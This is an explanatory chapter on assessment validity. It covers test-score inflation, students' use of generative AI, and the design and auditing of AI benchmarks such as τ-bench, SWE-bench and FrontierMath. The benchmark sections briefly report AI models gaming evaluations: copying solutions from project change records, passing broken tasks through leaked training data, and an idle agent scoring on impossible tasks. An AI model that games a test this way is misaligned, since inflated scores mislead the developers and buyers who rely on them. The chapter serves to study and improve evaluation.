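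The examiners also have to decide when to add the audit items. If they include them from the first year, they get a baseline from before teachers adapt to the test, but they must guess which patterns teachers will later exploit. Teachers may also learn to recognise the audit items, although examiners can make this harder by alternating several sets.

If the examiners wait a few years, they can see which tricks have spread, but they no longer have a baseline. They can't easily recover one from old questions, because test makers normally compare years by repeating some questions, and if teachers have coached pupils on those, the examiners will mistake better preparation for better mathematics. They could give both main and audit items to pupils in a place where the test has no consequences, but that is expensive, and those pupils may follow a different curriculum or not try. Comparing schools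 is cheaper. If the gap between main and audit items is 20 points in schools under heavy pressure and 8 points in others, the extra 12 points suggest more inflation in the first group. This comparison can't detect inflation common to all the schools.

Koretz, Jennings and colleagues ran the first three trials, on New York's state mathematics tests in three grades. By then, state officials had publicly admitted the scores were misleading. The researchers put audit items into a separate trial test in one study, put up to four into each version of the real test in another, and used questions on topics the state had recently started to test in the third.

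The researchers could not measure inflation directly from the gap in any of these trials, so they checked whether the gap was larger where earlier research would predict more coaching. It was larger in many of the comparisons, such as among pupils who had just missed the pass mark the year before and in poorer schools, but a number of others showed no such pattern. The researchers could easily have missed a real effect, because they had so few audit items and the first trial had small samples. The results support the idea, but they don't show that a state could already rely on it to correct its scores.

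This may be one reason why few testing systems use audit items. The items also take up space in an exam that pupils already find long, and officials can object to judging schools on topics the state never told them to teach. Politics is probably an obstacle too, because a minister who has promised higher scores gains little from a test that could show part of the rise was false. A body that doesn't depend on those scores should therefore probably write the audit items and publish the results.

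## Assessing students who have access to generative AI

Coaching a class for a test takes months and the pupils still have to answer the questions, but a student with a generative AI system can hand in good work without doing any of it. In a focus group for *The Perfect Storm* (2026), a report by the UK's Quality Assurance Agency for Higher Education, one student complained of putting a lot of time into an assignment and then hearing that friends had finished theirs in four minutes.

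Suppose the statistics teachers added a take-home assignment to their course some years ago. In the exam, they tell students to question each study, so the answers can't show whether students would notice a flaw unprompted. For the assignment, students get a twenty-page article about a job-training programme and two weeks to write a report advising a city council whether to fund it. A student who couldn't judge a study used to have few ways to produce a good report, short of paying someone else to write it. Now she can upload the article and ask an AI system to write the report. More students who can't judge a study will pass, so a pass becomes weaker evidence that a student can, as in the earlier example of 1,000 students and a new aid.

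### How students use AI

In the 2026 survey by the Higher Education Policy Institute (HEPI), a British think tank, and the education technology company Kortext, 94% of undergraduates said they used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% in 2024. *The Perfect Storm* also cites a survey of more than 6,500 UK students in which 30% did not use generative AI at all, so the exact share is uncertain.

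These figures don't show how many students pass without the competence. When HEPI (2025) surveyed 1,041 undergraduates for the previous year's report, they mainly used AI to explain concepts, summarise articles and suggest research ideas. Asking AI what "median" means doesn't undermine the statistics assignment, but a student who asks it to summarise the article's weaknesses has it do most of the intended work. In the same survey, 18% had put AI-generated text directly into their work. AcademicJobs, a recruitment site, gives 12% for the 2026 survey, up from 8% a year earlier. The 8% and HEPI's 18% probably come from different questions, so the trend in direct copying is unclear.

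In November 2026 the Office for Students, which regulates higher education in England, published *Making AI work for students* with Advance HE, a charity that supports university teaching. The study reports that students can often use AI to complete unsupervised assessments to a high standard without showing the knowledge and skills those assessments are meant to test. Students are frequently unclear about what their university permits, and staff usually can't tell whether a student has followed the rules.

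The researchers reached these conclusions through round tables, workshops, "listening events" and interviews held between June and September 2026. McVitty (2026), in *OfS and Advance HE assess the state of the sector for AI*, reports that more than 300 people took part, 91 of them students or student representatives. They came from at least 127 institutions, an average of two or three people each. Some of what participants reported was second-hand, such as classmates' boasts about using AI undetected. Such evidence can show that people in many places recognise a problem, but not how many degrees it affects.

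An experiment at the University of Reading gave more direct evidence. In 2024, Peter Scarfe and colleagues reported that they had submitted AI-written answers to unsupervised psychology exams under the names of invented students. Markers detected few of these answers and on average graded them higher than real students' answers. This was a removal test, because no student did the work being assessed. It covered only one subject at one university. However, newer AI systems are far more capable, so there is little reason to expect such exams to have become less vulnerable to AI-written answers.

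### Cheating as a threat to validity

Universities usually treat such results as a cheating problem and respond with rules, investigations and penalties. Dawson, Bearman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Validity matters more than cheating* that universities should be more concerned with validity.

One of their reasons is that people don't agree on what cheating is. Some researchers count reading a study guide instead of the set text as cheating, and with a long enough list of offences, more than 90% of students count as cheats. Dawson and colleagues also doubt the usual explanations of why cheating is wrong. If it is wrong because it harms learning, universities should also object to part-time jobs and hobbies. Cheating is unfair only if it gives one student an advantage over another, but when a university grades everyone against a fixed standard, one student's undeserved mark need not lower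 anyone else's. The remaining objection is that the university certifies a competence the student may not have. This is a problem of validity, and so is using an assessment that stops a disabled student from showing what she can do.

On this view, a university doesn't need to prove bad intent before it withholds credit. If a student's report gives no evidence that she can judge a study, giving it no marks "is simply assessment, not punishment". The university also has to count both the false fails an anti-cheating measure causes and the false passes it prevents.

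The reply about fairness works better for marks than for jobs. If an employer with one vacancy picks an applicant who cheated to get a higher grade, the honest applicant loses the job. Dawson and colleagues accept that graduates without the required skills devalue their classmates' degrees.

Removing blame could also weaken deterrence. Suppose a student has a 20% chance of passing alone and a 90% chance with AI, unless her teachers catch her, which happens 30% of the time. If being caught only means no credit, as with an ordinary fail, using AI raises her chance of passing from 20% to 63%. Dawson and colleagues allow stronger measures against persistent offenders, but their main answer would be to change the assignment, since a task is bad if breaking the rules helps so much.

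### Telling students the rules or changing the task

Many universities have tried to handle AI by telling students when they may use it. In a typical "traffic light" scheme, red means no AI, amber means AI for some purposes, such as planning, and green means free use. Corbin, Dawson and Liu (2025), in *Talk is cheap*, call this a discursive change, one that relies on instructions students can ignore. A structural change alters how the task works. The statistics teachers would be making a discursive change if they wrote "no AI" on the assignment sheet, and a structural one if they had students write the report in a supervised room without devices.

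Corbin and colleagues argue that traffic-light schemes create an "enforcement illusion". Drivers who run a red light risk a fine, whereas students who use AI at home on a "red" assignment risk very little, yet the scheme makes the assessment look secure. The marks also become a worse measure of learning if only some students obey, because they then partly reflect who obeyed.

Rules still help honest students, who want to know what they may do. Dawson and colleagues cite strong evidence that honour codes, in which students promise to act with integrity, are associated with lower rates of cheating. But the reductions are very small, so universities should not rely on these codes when awarding degrees.

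### Detecting AI-written text

An AI detector is a program that estimates whether a text came from an AI system. It appeals to universities because they can keep the same assignment and enforce the rule afterwards. A reliable detector would stop students from submitting AI text unchanged, but they could still get the ideas from AI and write the sentences themselves, which is the more serious shortcut in the statistics assignment.

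Detectors also don't measure whether a student understood the work. A student who understood the job-training study and asked AI to tidy her English might trigger a detector, while one who copied a friend's argument would not.

Even an accurate detector would leave the teachers unsure. Suppose that AI wrote most of the text in 400 of 1,000 reports, and that the detector flags 70% of those and 2% of the rest. It flags 280 AI-written reports and 12 others, so 96% of the flags are right. But of the 708 reports it doesn't flag, 120, or 17%, are AI-written. Dawson and colleagues warn that detectors can give markers false confidence in the work that passes. If only 50 of the 1,000 reports were AI-written, the same detector would flag 35 of them and 19 others, so more than a third of the accusations would be false.

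Real detectors may do worse, especially once students learn to edit the text. The OfS reports that detection tools do not identify AI use consistently and reliably. Gray Mytton of the awarding organisation NCFE told the education newspaper FE Week that training human markers to spot AI text can increase false positives.

AI detection software takes little staff time to run, but investigating its flags takes a lot, and its mistakes can harm students. Some people who spoke to the QAA thought detectors were biased against students whose first language is not English, and an international student may face worse consequences than others if found guilty. Students also described adding deliberate errors to make their work seem human, which makes it worse evidence of what they can do. A flag might be a reason to talk to a student, but it's too weak as evidence to decide a mark.

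### Records of the writing process

Teachers can ask for evidence of how a student produced the work, such as notes, drafts, a document's editing history or an account of how she found her sources. This makes it harder to submit a report generated in one go, but students can fake this evidence. A student can ask an AI for three rough drafts as easily as one finished report, or slowly retype AI text so that the editing history looks natural.

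A process record also misses thinking that isn't written down. A student who sees the flaw while walking home and writes the report in an hour leaves a thinner record than one who rearranges paragraphs for a week. If teachers give marks for the record, they reward a way of working that was never a stated aim of the statistics course.

If reading each student's drafts and notes takes 20 minutes, the statistics teachers need 40 extra hours for 120 students. University staff told the QAA that markers already short of time feared having to read another 70 pages of evidence. Some students felt that such assessment checked whether they had cheated instead of letting them show what they had learned. These accounts come from volunteers and describe how the records feel to use, not whether they reduce false passes. Drafts are probably most useful for feedback, because a teacher who sees one in the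 first week can still help.

### Supervised exams

Supervision is the most direct way to enforce a "no AI" rule. In a room without phones or laptops, students can't easily consult a chatbot or hand the work to someone else. When they work at home, teachers may be left with suspicions. *Brown Professor Suspects Most of His Class Used AI to Cheat* (Whitford, 2026) describes how Roberto Serrano, an economics professor, set his first take-home midterm in nearly two decades because a gunman had killed two students at the university a few months earlier and many of his students were anxious about being in a classroom. He came to suspect that most of the class had used AI.

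Supervision doesn't stop all cheating. Dawson and colleagues cite a 2021 study, from before ChatGPT, that found more cheating with outside help in exams than in assignments. They are particularly doubtful about remote proctoring, in which software or a person watches students at home through a webcam. Students score lower in proctored exams than in unsupervised online ones, and researchers infer that proctoring deters cheating. But being watched may also lower competent students' scores by making them nervous. Dawson and colleagues knew of no peer-reviewed evidence that remote proctoring detects cheating effectively, and they knew of some evidence that it doesn't.

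An exam can't assess work that takes longer than a few hours. The statistics students can't search for a second study, put a draft aside and return to it, or respond to criticism. Exams also reward speed and handwriting unless the examiners allow plenty of time and supply locked-down computers. The main practical difficulties are providing rooms, supervisors and arrangements for students who need different conditions, and universities with large courses already struggle to find enough rooms.

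Teachers can avoid some of this loss by separating supervision from other restrictions. An exam can be secure even if students bring notes, use a calculator or read a long article beforehand.

### Oral defence

In an oral defence, students answer questions about written work they have submitted, which exposes those who can't explain it. Emily Hammer, who teaches at the University of Pennsylvania, forbids AI in her students' papers but tells them she can't enforce the rule. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Perfect homework, blank stares*, she pairs the papers with oral exams, which will be very stressful for anyone who didn't write their own paper. In Corbin and colleagues' terms, she has added a structural change to a discursive rule.

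The time needed varies widely. Several times a semester, biomedical engineering students at Cornell University meet with an instructor for 20 minutes after handing in a problem set. One round of these meetings would take the statistics teachers 40 hours. In another Cornell course, a professor gives each of 180 students a four-minute mock interview, which takes 12 hours in all. Four minutes may be enough to check whether a student has read her own report, but not to test judgment across several kinds of study.

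Panos Ipeirotis, a professor at New York University, reduced the staff time by having an AI system conduct the oral exam in his course. Students could take it from home at any hour, and the system adapted its questions to their answers. But a student at home could have a second AI system suggest what to say, which brings back the original problem. One student found that the examiner paused oddly and asked several questions at once, which made the exam harder for reasons unrelated to the course.

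Instructors and students provided these accounts, and some students who were nervous at first came to prefer oral exams. Their satisfaction doesn't show that the marks are valid. To check validity, a university would have to compare oral exam marks with another good measure of the same competence.

Oral exams may also measure how smoothly someone speaks. *In the scramble to AI-proof assessment, fluency isn't competence* (Hurst, 2026) objects to rubrics that reward "confident delivery" or a "prompt and concise response". About one adult in a hundred stammers, and a long silence may be a speech block unrelated to the student's knowledge. Giving students who stammer 25% more time doesn't remove the block or the pressure of performing live. Anxious students can have similar trouble, though Carolyn Aslan, who leads Cornell's training in oral exams, says it helps to explain the format beforehand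 and start with easy questions.

Hurst's simplest fix is to remove fluency from the rubric unless the course teaches public speaking. This requires no extra resources, but examiners may still be influenced by a confident voice, as essay graders are by polished prose. He also suggests having students record their presentations and answer written questions later. That would help students who stammer, but any student who answers at home can use AI to write both the script and the replies. Having students answer the follow-up questions in writing, in a supervised room, would remove the pressure to speak without giving them access to AI.

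### Tasks that permit AI

Teachers who can't keep AI out of an assignment can permit it, but they then have to measure what the student adds to the AI's work.

Many teachers ask students to criticise an AI-generated answer, but a student can do this without using their own judgment by pasting the answer into another AI system and asking what is wrong with it. The statistics teachers can check whether the task requires a student by repeating the Reading experiment on a small scale. They give the AI system only the assignment sheet and the article, generate ten reports, and mix them with the students' reports before grading.

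Suppose the ten AI-only reports score between 64 and 68 points, and the students' reports score between 50 and 85. The students are clearly affecting the quality, some for the worse. But with a pass mark of 40, every student could pass by submitting the system's first attempt. For a pass to be evidence that the student contributed, the teachers would have to set the mark above 68. They would also have to repeat the check whenever students get a better system, and the pass mark could soon be higher than first-year students can fairly be expected to reach.

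The preprint *When Students Use AI* offers a checklist for designers of such tasks. It describes ten threats to validity along a chain of inferences like Kane's and suggests evidence that teachers can collect locally. A checklist can help teachers find a weak inference, but they still have to test whether their fix works.

A university that permits AI has to run and repeat these checks. It also has to make access fair, because some students can afford better systems than others. It can supply one system to everyone, though students differ in how well they use it. Some students also refuse to use AI on environmental or ethical grounds. *The Perfect Storm* describes universities that never require AI use and others that require it with no alternative. If the claim is that a student can work with AI, one who does the task without it hasn't shown this, however good her report is. To excuse her,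 the university needs a different claim or a different route to the degree.

### The two-lane model

The University of Sydney and the University of Bath use a two-lane model of assessment. In Bath's version, described in *Making AI work for students* (Fleming and Harrison-Graves, 2026), every assessment must either take place in a closed environment without AI or assume that students will use it. This rules out unsupervised assignments that forbid AI.

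The secure lane protects claims about what students can do alone, and the open lane allows longer projects that don't fit into an exam. Together they can cover more of the construct than either could by itself. This fits the argument by Dawson and colleagues that no single assessment can deal with every threat to validity, so universities should combine different kinds of assessment, at different times and with different assessors.

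However, the way teachers combine the marks can undo the protection. Suppose the statistics assignment counts for 60% of the course mark and the exam for 40%. A student who gets 85 for an AI-written report and 15 in the exam scores 57 overall, above a pass mark of 40. The teachers can prevent this by requiring students to pass the secure lane, whatever their total.

A university also has to decide which outcomes need secure evidence. Testing everything twice in every course would be expensive, so it might place secure assessments at a few points in a degree where later courses depend on the result. This requires departments to plan together, which is harder than letting each teacher set the rules on AI use with a traffic-light scheme.

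There is little evidence yet about how well the model works. Fleming and Harrison-Graves report that it has made Bath's assessments more resilient, but give no figures for false passes or coverage. Based on interviews with leaders at more than 28 universities, Wonkhe (2026), a British higher education publication, describes a shift from traffic lights to "open vs closed" assessments. The external reviews of universities summarised in *The Perfect Storm* more often found two-lane models in policies and guidance than in established practice.

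### The debate over secure assessment in England

The Office for Students' *Regulatory framework* requires universities and colleges to ensure that "each assessment is valid and reliable". The regulator's argument in November 2026 follows from this rule. If students can complete an assessment with AI undetected, the university doesn't know whether they have the competence their degree certifies. The OfS concludes that secure approaches "will often be the most effective" because they give high confidence that students are showing their own knowledge and skills. It also welcomes well-designed tasks that use AI. Universities that fail to develop reliable checks could break their registration conditions and face sanctions, according to UA.News' *England’s regulator calls for return to in-person exams due to AI*, which relays a report in *The Guardian*.

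Critics responded within days. In Times Higher Education's *Returning to in-person exams ‘the worst thing we could do’* (2026), Kelly Coate, provost of Richmond American University London, objects that these exams would test students' skills poorly. Rust (2026), in *Don’t throw the formative baby out with the AI-tainted bathwater*, fears that universities will use the advice as an excuse to abandon coursework and decades of progress in assessment. He blames *The Guardian*'s summary more than the advice itself. The regulator's report uses the word "traditional" only once, when discussing the University of Melbourne's list of secure assessments. That list includes practical options as well as closed-book exams. Fleming, a director at the OfS, and Harrison-Graves, of Advance HE, also mention presentations, performances and practical assessments.

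The two sides are partly concerned with different problems. Supervision helps establish whose work teachers are grading, while the critics are concerned with how much of the subject that work covers. An exam that reduces a history degree to four timed essays leaves a serious gap in coverage, even if nobody cheats. Still, critics can't fairly compare that exam with coursework as it was before generative AI. A dissertation covers more of what historians do, but if AI may have written it, examiners can't be sure how much of it is evidence of what the student can do. A university could keep the dissertation and question students about it in person, though oral exams take time and raise problems of fairness.

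McVitty agrees that universities are responsible for their standards, and objects mainly to how little practical help they are getting. Their staff have to redesign assessments with little money, no clear plan and colleagues who disagree. She thinks universities need advice on how to respond more than on what to achieve. The regulator's preference for secure assessment is reasonable where a degree certifies that someone can work alone, but a university that responds with the cheapest possible exam may only replace the problem of false passes with that of a test that measures less of the intended learning.

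### Two versions of the statistics assignment

The statistics teachers now split their take-home assignment into a secure version and an AI-permitted version.

For the secure version, students spend three hours in a supervised room with a printed article they have not seen before. They may use the same aids as in the exam. They write one page advising the council whether to fund the job training programme. As in the original assignment, nobody tells them to examine the design. The article comes in two versions, as with the cashier study. A random half of the class reads that people volunteered for the training, and the other half reads that the organisers chose participants by lot.

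After collecting the advice, the teachers ask students, on a second sheet, what would change if the organisers had chosen people in the other way, and why. Asking earlier would reveal what matters. Because students answer in writing, the teachers get much of the benefit of an oral defence without holding 40 hours of interviews or penalising students who stammer.

In the AI-permitted version, students have two weeks and a university-supplied AI system. They must also find a second study of a similar programme and explain to the council why the two results agree or differ. The teachers mix in AI-only reports, as before, and set the pass mark above the best of them.

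| | Secure version | AI-permitted version |
|---|---|---|
| Claim that a pass can support | Students can judge a full article alone and notice a serious flaw in its design without a prompt | Students can use this AI system to write a better report than it writes from the assignment sheet alone |
| What a pass leaves open | Whether they can find studies, or improve a report over several weeks | Whether they can judge a study without AI |
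| Main source of false passes | A lucky judgment about a single article | Help from another person, or from a better AI system than the one the teachers tested |
| Main source of false fails | Slow reading, or nerves in the exam room | A pass mark that rises with each new AI system |

The secure version covers only one article, which is too small a sample for it to replace the twelve-summary exam. The teachers should require students to pass both before skipping the refresher, because students in research methods will need to do this work themselves. The teachers can report the AI-permitted mark separately for employers who want to know how well a graduate works with AI.

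The AI-permitted version may not remain valid as a graded task. If the system's own reports become as good as those of the best students, no pass mark can separate a student who contributed something from one who didn't. The teachers could then still set the assignment for practice and give feedback on it, but they should stop counting it towards the grade.

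## Building AI benchmarks that require the intended capability

Before the statistics teachers could grade students who used an AI system, they had to find out what the system could do alone. Developers regularly test this in their own systems, mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a set of tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and its score is a proxy for a capability. Companies compare scores when choosing a system to buy, and developers use them when deciding whether a new system is safe to release.

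*Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns et al., 2025) divides a benchmark into a phenomenon (the construct), a task, a metric and a claim. In GSM8K, a widely used set of school mathematics problems, the phenomenon is multi-step mathematical reasoning, the task is to answer word problems, the metric is the share of final answers that exactly match the answer key, and the claim is whatever people conclude from the score, perhaps that a system "can reason". A benchmark can fail in the same ways as Benny's tests. A system might match the key without reasoning, or reason well but give its answer in a form that the key doesn't contain.

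### What designers report about their benchmarks

Bean and colleagues had 29 experts review 445 benchmarks for language models from papers at leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Of these papers, 78.2% defined the phenomenon they meant to measure, although nearly half of the definitions were contested. Only 53.4% offered evidence of construct validity, and 16.0% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare systems.

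Without such estimates, readers can mistake luck for progress. On a benchmark of 500 tasks, a score of 80% has a 95% margin of error of about 3.5 points, so a rival's 82% may mean nothing. (Comparing the two systems task by task usually gives a more precise answer.)

Many designers also used whatever tasks were easiest to get. Bean and colleagues give the example of a benchmark that reuses questions from a mathematics competition that forbids calculators. The examiners chose numbers that people can work with on paper, so the score would not predict how well a system handles larger ones. A coached pupil who knows only whole-number triangles has a similar gap.

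The review assessed benchmarks by what their designers wrote down, and a sound benchmark can come with a poor paper. The "evidence" in the 53.4% was sometimes only an argument that the tasks were realistic. Two reviewers reading the same paper agreed only moderately, at 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The review also left out benchmarks that companies released without peer review, some of which are very influential.

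### GSM8K under the checklist

Bean and colleagues turned their findings into eight recommendations and applied them to GSM8K, which does well on several. Its designers clearly described the scope as school problems that need only basic arithmetic, wrote the problems from scratch, and reported results over repeated runs.

The designers also said that the difficulty came from both reading comprehension and logical reasoning. A low score could therefore mean a weakness in either, and Bean and colleagues suggest labelling each problem by how much of each skill it requires. A system might also set up a problem correctly but make a multiplication error, which is irrelevant if the construct is reasoning. The designers gave their own system a calculator, but others who run the benchmark might not. A fairer rule would let every system answer with an expression such as 3 × (14 − 5) and have the scoring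 program calculate the result.

GSM8K had no held-out problems for later checks, and its designers did not analyse what kinds of mistakes systems made. Scores dropped significantly on similar problems that other researchers wrote later, probably because the original problems had got into training data. Bean and colleagues conclude that GSM8K is a generally valid measure of performance on school mathematics questions, but they are less satisfied when people use it to support claims about logical reasoning.

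### Designing from the evidence backwards

The checklist helps find faults in a finished benchmark, but a designer would rather avoid them. *ECBD* (Liu, Blodgett and colleagues, 2024) adapts evidence-centred design, the method the statistics teachers used for their exam, to benchmarks. The designer first states who will use the scores and for what, and then makes five sets of decisions. The example here is an imaginary benchmark for AI agents (systems that use software tools to carry out tasks in several steps) that handle an airline's customer service.

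| Module | What the designer decides | In the airline benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | What to measure, and why the users need it | Applying the airline's ticket rules to a customer's request |
| Content | Which tasks could reveal the capability | Requests that the rules allow, and very similar ones that they forbid |
| Adaptation | How to set up and instruct each system | The same rules, tools and instructions for all systems |
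| Assembly | Which tasks to use, and how many | Enough tasks for every type of ticket |
| Evidence | How to score each response and combine the scores | Check the final booking and what the agent told the customer |

For every decision, the designer has to describe the choice, justify it and find support for the justification. Designers tend to skip the last step. Some stereotyping benchmarks, for instance, include true statements, such as that Afghanistan borders Pakistan and that most Afghans are Muslim. A system that prefers such a sentence to its alternative hasn't shown a harmful bias, and an expert checking whether each item measured harmful bias would have noticed the problem.

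Adaptation needs more care with machines than with students. Some language models answer poorly when a question is formatted in certain ways, so a low score can reflect the format instead of the capability. Liu and colleagues applied their method to three well-known benchmarks, BoolQ, SuperGLUE and HELM, and found that the benchmarks' documentation generally lacked justification and evidence for many design choices. The method can't supply that evidence, so a designer could fill in all five modules with convenient assumptions.

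### Task validity and outcome validity

Agents pose a harder design problem than question-and-answer systems, because they act in an environment that may contain shortcuts nobody planned. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, set two conditions for a trustworthy score:

- **Task validity:** an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target capability.
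- **Outcome validity:** the grader marks the task as passed if and only if the agent completed it.

"If and only if" rules out false fails as well as false passes. If no agent can complete a task because a website limits how many requests it accepts, the task violates the first condition, just as a task with a shortcut does.

Zhu and colleagues' best-known example comes from τ-bench, a customer service benchmark. Some of its airline tasks are deliberately impossible, such as changing a ticket when the rules forbid it. The right response is to refuse, which leaves the booking as it was. The researchers tested an agent that only returned empty responses. It could not look up a booking or apply a rule, but it passed 38% of the airline tasks, more than an agent built on GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models.

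Designers can first test an agent that does nothing, which is an easy removal test because it removes the whole capability at once. In the airline case, they could pair each impossible request with an almost identical one that the rules allow, and give credit only when the agent gets both right, so that the idle agent scores zero.

Zhu and colleagues applied their checklist to ten popular benchmarks and found problems with task validity in seven and with outcome validity in seven. On SWE-Lancer, a benchmark of software jobs, an agent could score 100% without completing any of them. Another benchmark left correct answers in the computer's memory, where an agent could read them. They also used the checklist to repair a cybersecurity benchmark, CVE-Bench, and cut its overestimate of agents' performance by 33 percentage points.

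Some designers now follow the checklist from the start. For example, in *Automating ML for Science* (2026), agents try to improve on published machine learning results without access to the test data. A separate evaluation agent computes the scores with a standard program, and an auditing agent inspects every run for signs of gaming. The benchmark still lacks a human baseline, so a score doesn't show how an agent compares with the researchers whose work it is meant to do.

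### Unit tests, state checks, model judges and people

A benchmark with thousands of runs needs a fast grader, but fast graders make mistakes. In the following table, a false pass means the grader passed a task the agent did not complete, and a false fail means the grader failed a task the agent completed.

| Grader | What it checks | Typical false pass | Typical false fail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether code gives the expected results on chosen inputs | An incomplete fix, where no test covers the missing part | A correct fix that names a function differently from the tests |
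| State check | Whether files or a database end up as expected | An agent that also damages something outside the check | A second acceptable result that the key omits |
| Model judge | Whether a response meets a rubric, according to a language model | A confident but wrong answer | A correct answer in an unfamiliar form |
| Human review | Whether an expert accepts the work | Plausible work with a flaw that takes hours to find | Sound work in a style the expert dislikes |

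Unit tests and state checks are cheap and give the same result every time, so they suit tasks whose outcome a program can inspect. Their consistency can also hide their faults. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) points out that scoring by a single fixed rule leaves no second rater to disagree with it. The designer has to provide one, for example by asking engineers to judge a sample of passed and failed attempts without seeing the scores.

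Model judges can grade reports and conversations that a unit test can't, but their errors are harder to predict. Zhu and colleagues recommend testing a judge's accuracy and consistency before relying on it. Many researchers don't report such checks. In Caban's survey of 55 papers on agent evaluation, 26 gave no measure of agreement between raters that corrected for chance. Caban chose the papers deliberately, so this proportion is not an estimate for the whole field.

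A judge can be particularly misleading when it reports no failures. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a judge for customer transactions that caught only about a fifth of the failure patterns people had found. A hypothetical judge with an independent one-in-five chance of catching each failure would have an 11% chance of reporting none if ten conversations went wrong.

Human experts are usually the best standard for open-ended work, but like essay graders, they are slow, expensive and inconsistent. A sensible compromise is to have a program or a model judge grade every run and have people check a random sample. Designers can also use that sample to correct the automated scores.

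### Correcting a pass rate for grader error

Suppose a grader passes 60% of a system's attempts. Human checks show that it passes 10% of the attempts that really failed and fails 15% of those that really succeeded. If t is the true success rate, the observed passes come from two sources:

0.60 = t × (1 − 0.15) + (1 − t) × 0.10

Solving for t gives

t = (0.60 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.10 − 0.15) = 0.50 / 0.75 ≈ 67%

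The system is better than it looked, because the grader wrongly failed more attempts than it wrongly passed. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model judges, estimating their error rates from responses that people have also graded. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the uncertainty of the corrected score, which depends on both the number of human-graded responses and the number of attempts.

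A designer who uses the same error rates for every system assumes that the grader treats all systems alike. Suppose a second system also has an observed pass rate of 60%, but writes so persuasively that the grader passes 25% of its failed attempts. Its true rate is (0.60 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25 − 0.15), or about 58%. Anyone who reused the first system's error rates would report 67% for both.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) states this assumption explicitly and warns that the correction is unstable when the judge is weak. If both error rates were 40%, the denominator would be 0.20, and a 2-point sampling error in the observed rate would become a 10-point error in the corrected rate.

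Researchers can't always check whether a model judge has the same error rates on all their data as on the examples used to estimate those rates. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), a model judge decided whether points raised by different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. The researchers estimated its error rates from 164 pairs of points and used them to correct its results for 65,704 pairs. Many of the 65,704 pairs came from two human reviewers, but none of the 164 did, so the researchers describe the assumption of equal error rates as plausible but untested.

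The correction addresses outcome validity by estimating how many tasks a system completed. If the tasks have shortcuts, the 67% figure can be an accurate count of completed tasks and still not measure the intended capability. Caban proposes that losses of validity compound across the stages of a benchmark. One that keeps 70% of the valid signal in its tasks, 80% in its simulated users and 75% in its grading would keep only 42% overall. This is a useful warning against checking one stage and trusting the rest, but Caban presents it as a conceptual bound, not a theorem. Nobody has a settled way to measure "valid signal" in percentages, and errors at different stages can partly cancel out in the final score.

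### Audits of three benchmarks in 2026

SWE-bench Verified was long the standard benchmark for AI programmers. Each of its 500 tasks comes from a real fault in open-source software, and an AI system must write a fix that passes hidden tests. Three software engineers checked each task before OpenAI released the set in 2024. At least six engineers later reviewed each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least 59.4% of these 138 tasks had serious flaws.

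In 35.5% of the 138 tasks, the tests required details that a correct fix doesn't need. One task's tests required a new function called `get_annotation`, but the instructions never mentioned that name, so a system that called it anything else failed. In another 18.8%, the tests covered work that the instructions hadn't mentioned. In one of these tasks, the original programmer had fixed three faults at once, but the instructions described only one.

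The flawed tasks make up about 16% of the whole benchmark. If no system could solve them honestly, the highest fair score would be about 84%, and the best systems had already reached 80.9%. OpenAI therefore stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

This audit was more likely to find false fails than false passes because it covered only tasks that a strong system tended to fail. Zhu and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents could pass 5.2% of the tasks with incorrect fixes. A developer that audits only its systems' failures will tend to find reasons to raise their scores, so an even-handed audit should also sample the passes.

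OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation five months later. The best pass rate on its 731 public tasks had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes a filter that flagged 286 tasks for closer review. AI agents reviewed them, with a researcher making the final decision, and judged 200 broken. Human engineers, five to a task, judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark is broken. In the forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an independent auditor estimates that 15 to 24% of the tasks are unsolvable.

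These figures imply that systems passed many broken tasks. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a system that passes 80% of all tasks must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Some broken tasks had tests so thin that an incomplete fix could pass. In others, a system may have guessed what the tests checked for or already had the answer. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the testing company Artificial Analysis had dropped the benchmark after finding that some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

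FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research organisation Epoch AI, had a different weakness. Expert mathematicians wrote and vetted the problems, but many contained errors. An AI-assisted review in May 2026 flagged fatal errors in about a third of them, and Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) reports that an update in June addressed errors in 42%. According to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, which collects Epoch's announcements, scores rose after the update but the ranking of systems stayed broadly similar.

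If the benchmark's errors lowered every strong system's score by about the same amount, the old scores are still nearly as useful for choosing between two of those systems. But anyone who used them to argue that AI could not yet do a certain kind of mathematics may have been wrong.

### Contamination

A benchmark with perfect tasks and a perfect grader can still fail if the answers were in the system's training data. This is called contamination, and the closest equivalent for students is a leaked exam. It can happen without any intent to cheat, because developers train language models on huge collections of public text and code that may include the benchmark.

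OpenAI found strong signs that models had seen SWE-bench Verified tasks or their solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the auditors considered almost impossible, and in one case its written reasoning mentioned a software option that wasn't in the instructions but had been introduced in a later release. These tasks in effect served as audit items, because a system could hardly pass them legitimately. OpenAI then had another model question GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash about the tasks. All three reproduced details of some original fixes or instructions, and Gemini did so when given only a task's identification number.

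The questioning shows that these models had seen some of the material, but not how much that raised their scores. A designer can estimate the effect by comparing scores on the old tasks with scores on new ones of equal difficulty, as researchers did for GSM8K. Any difference in difficulty between the two sets will distort the estimate.

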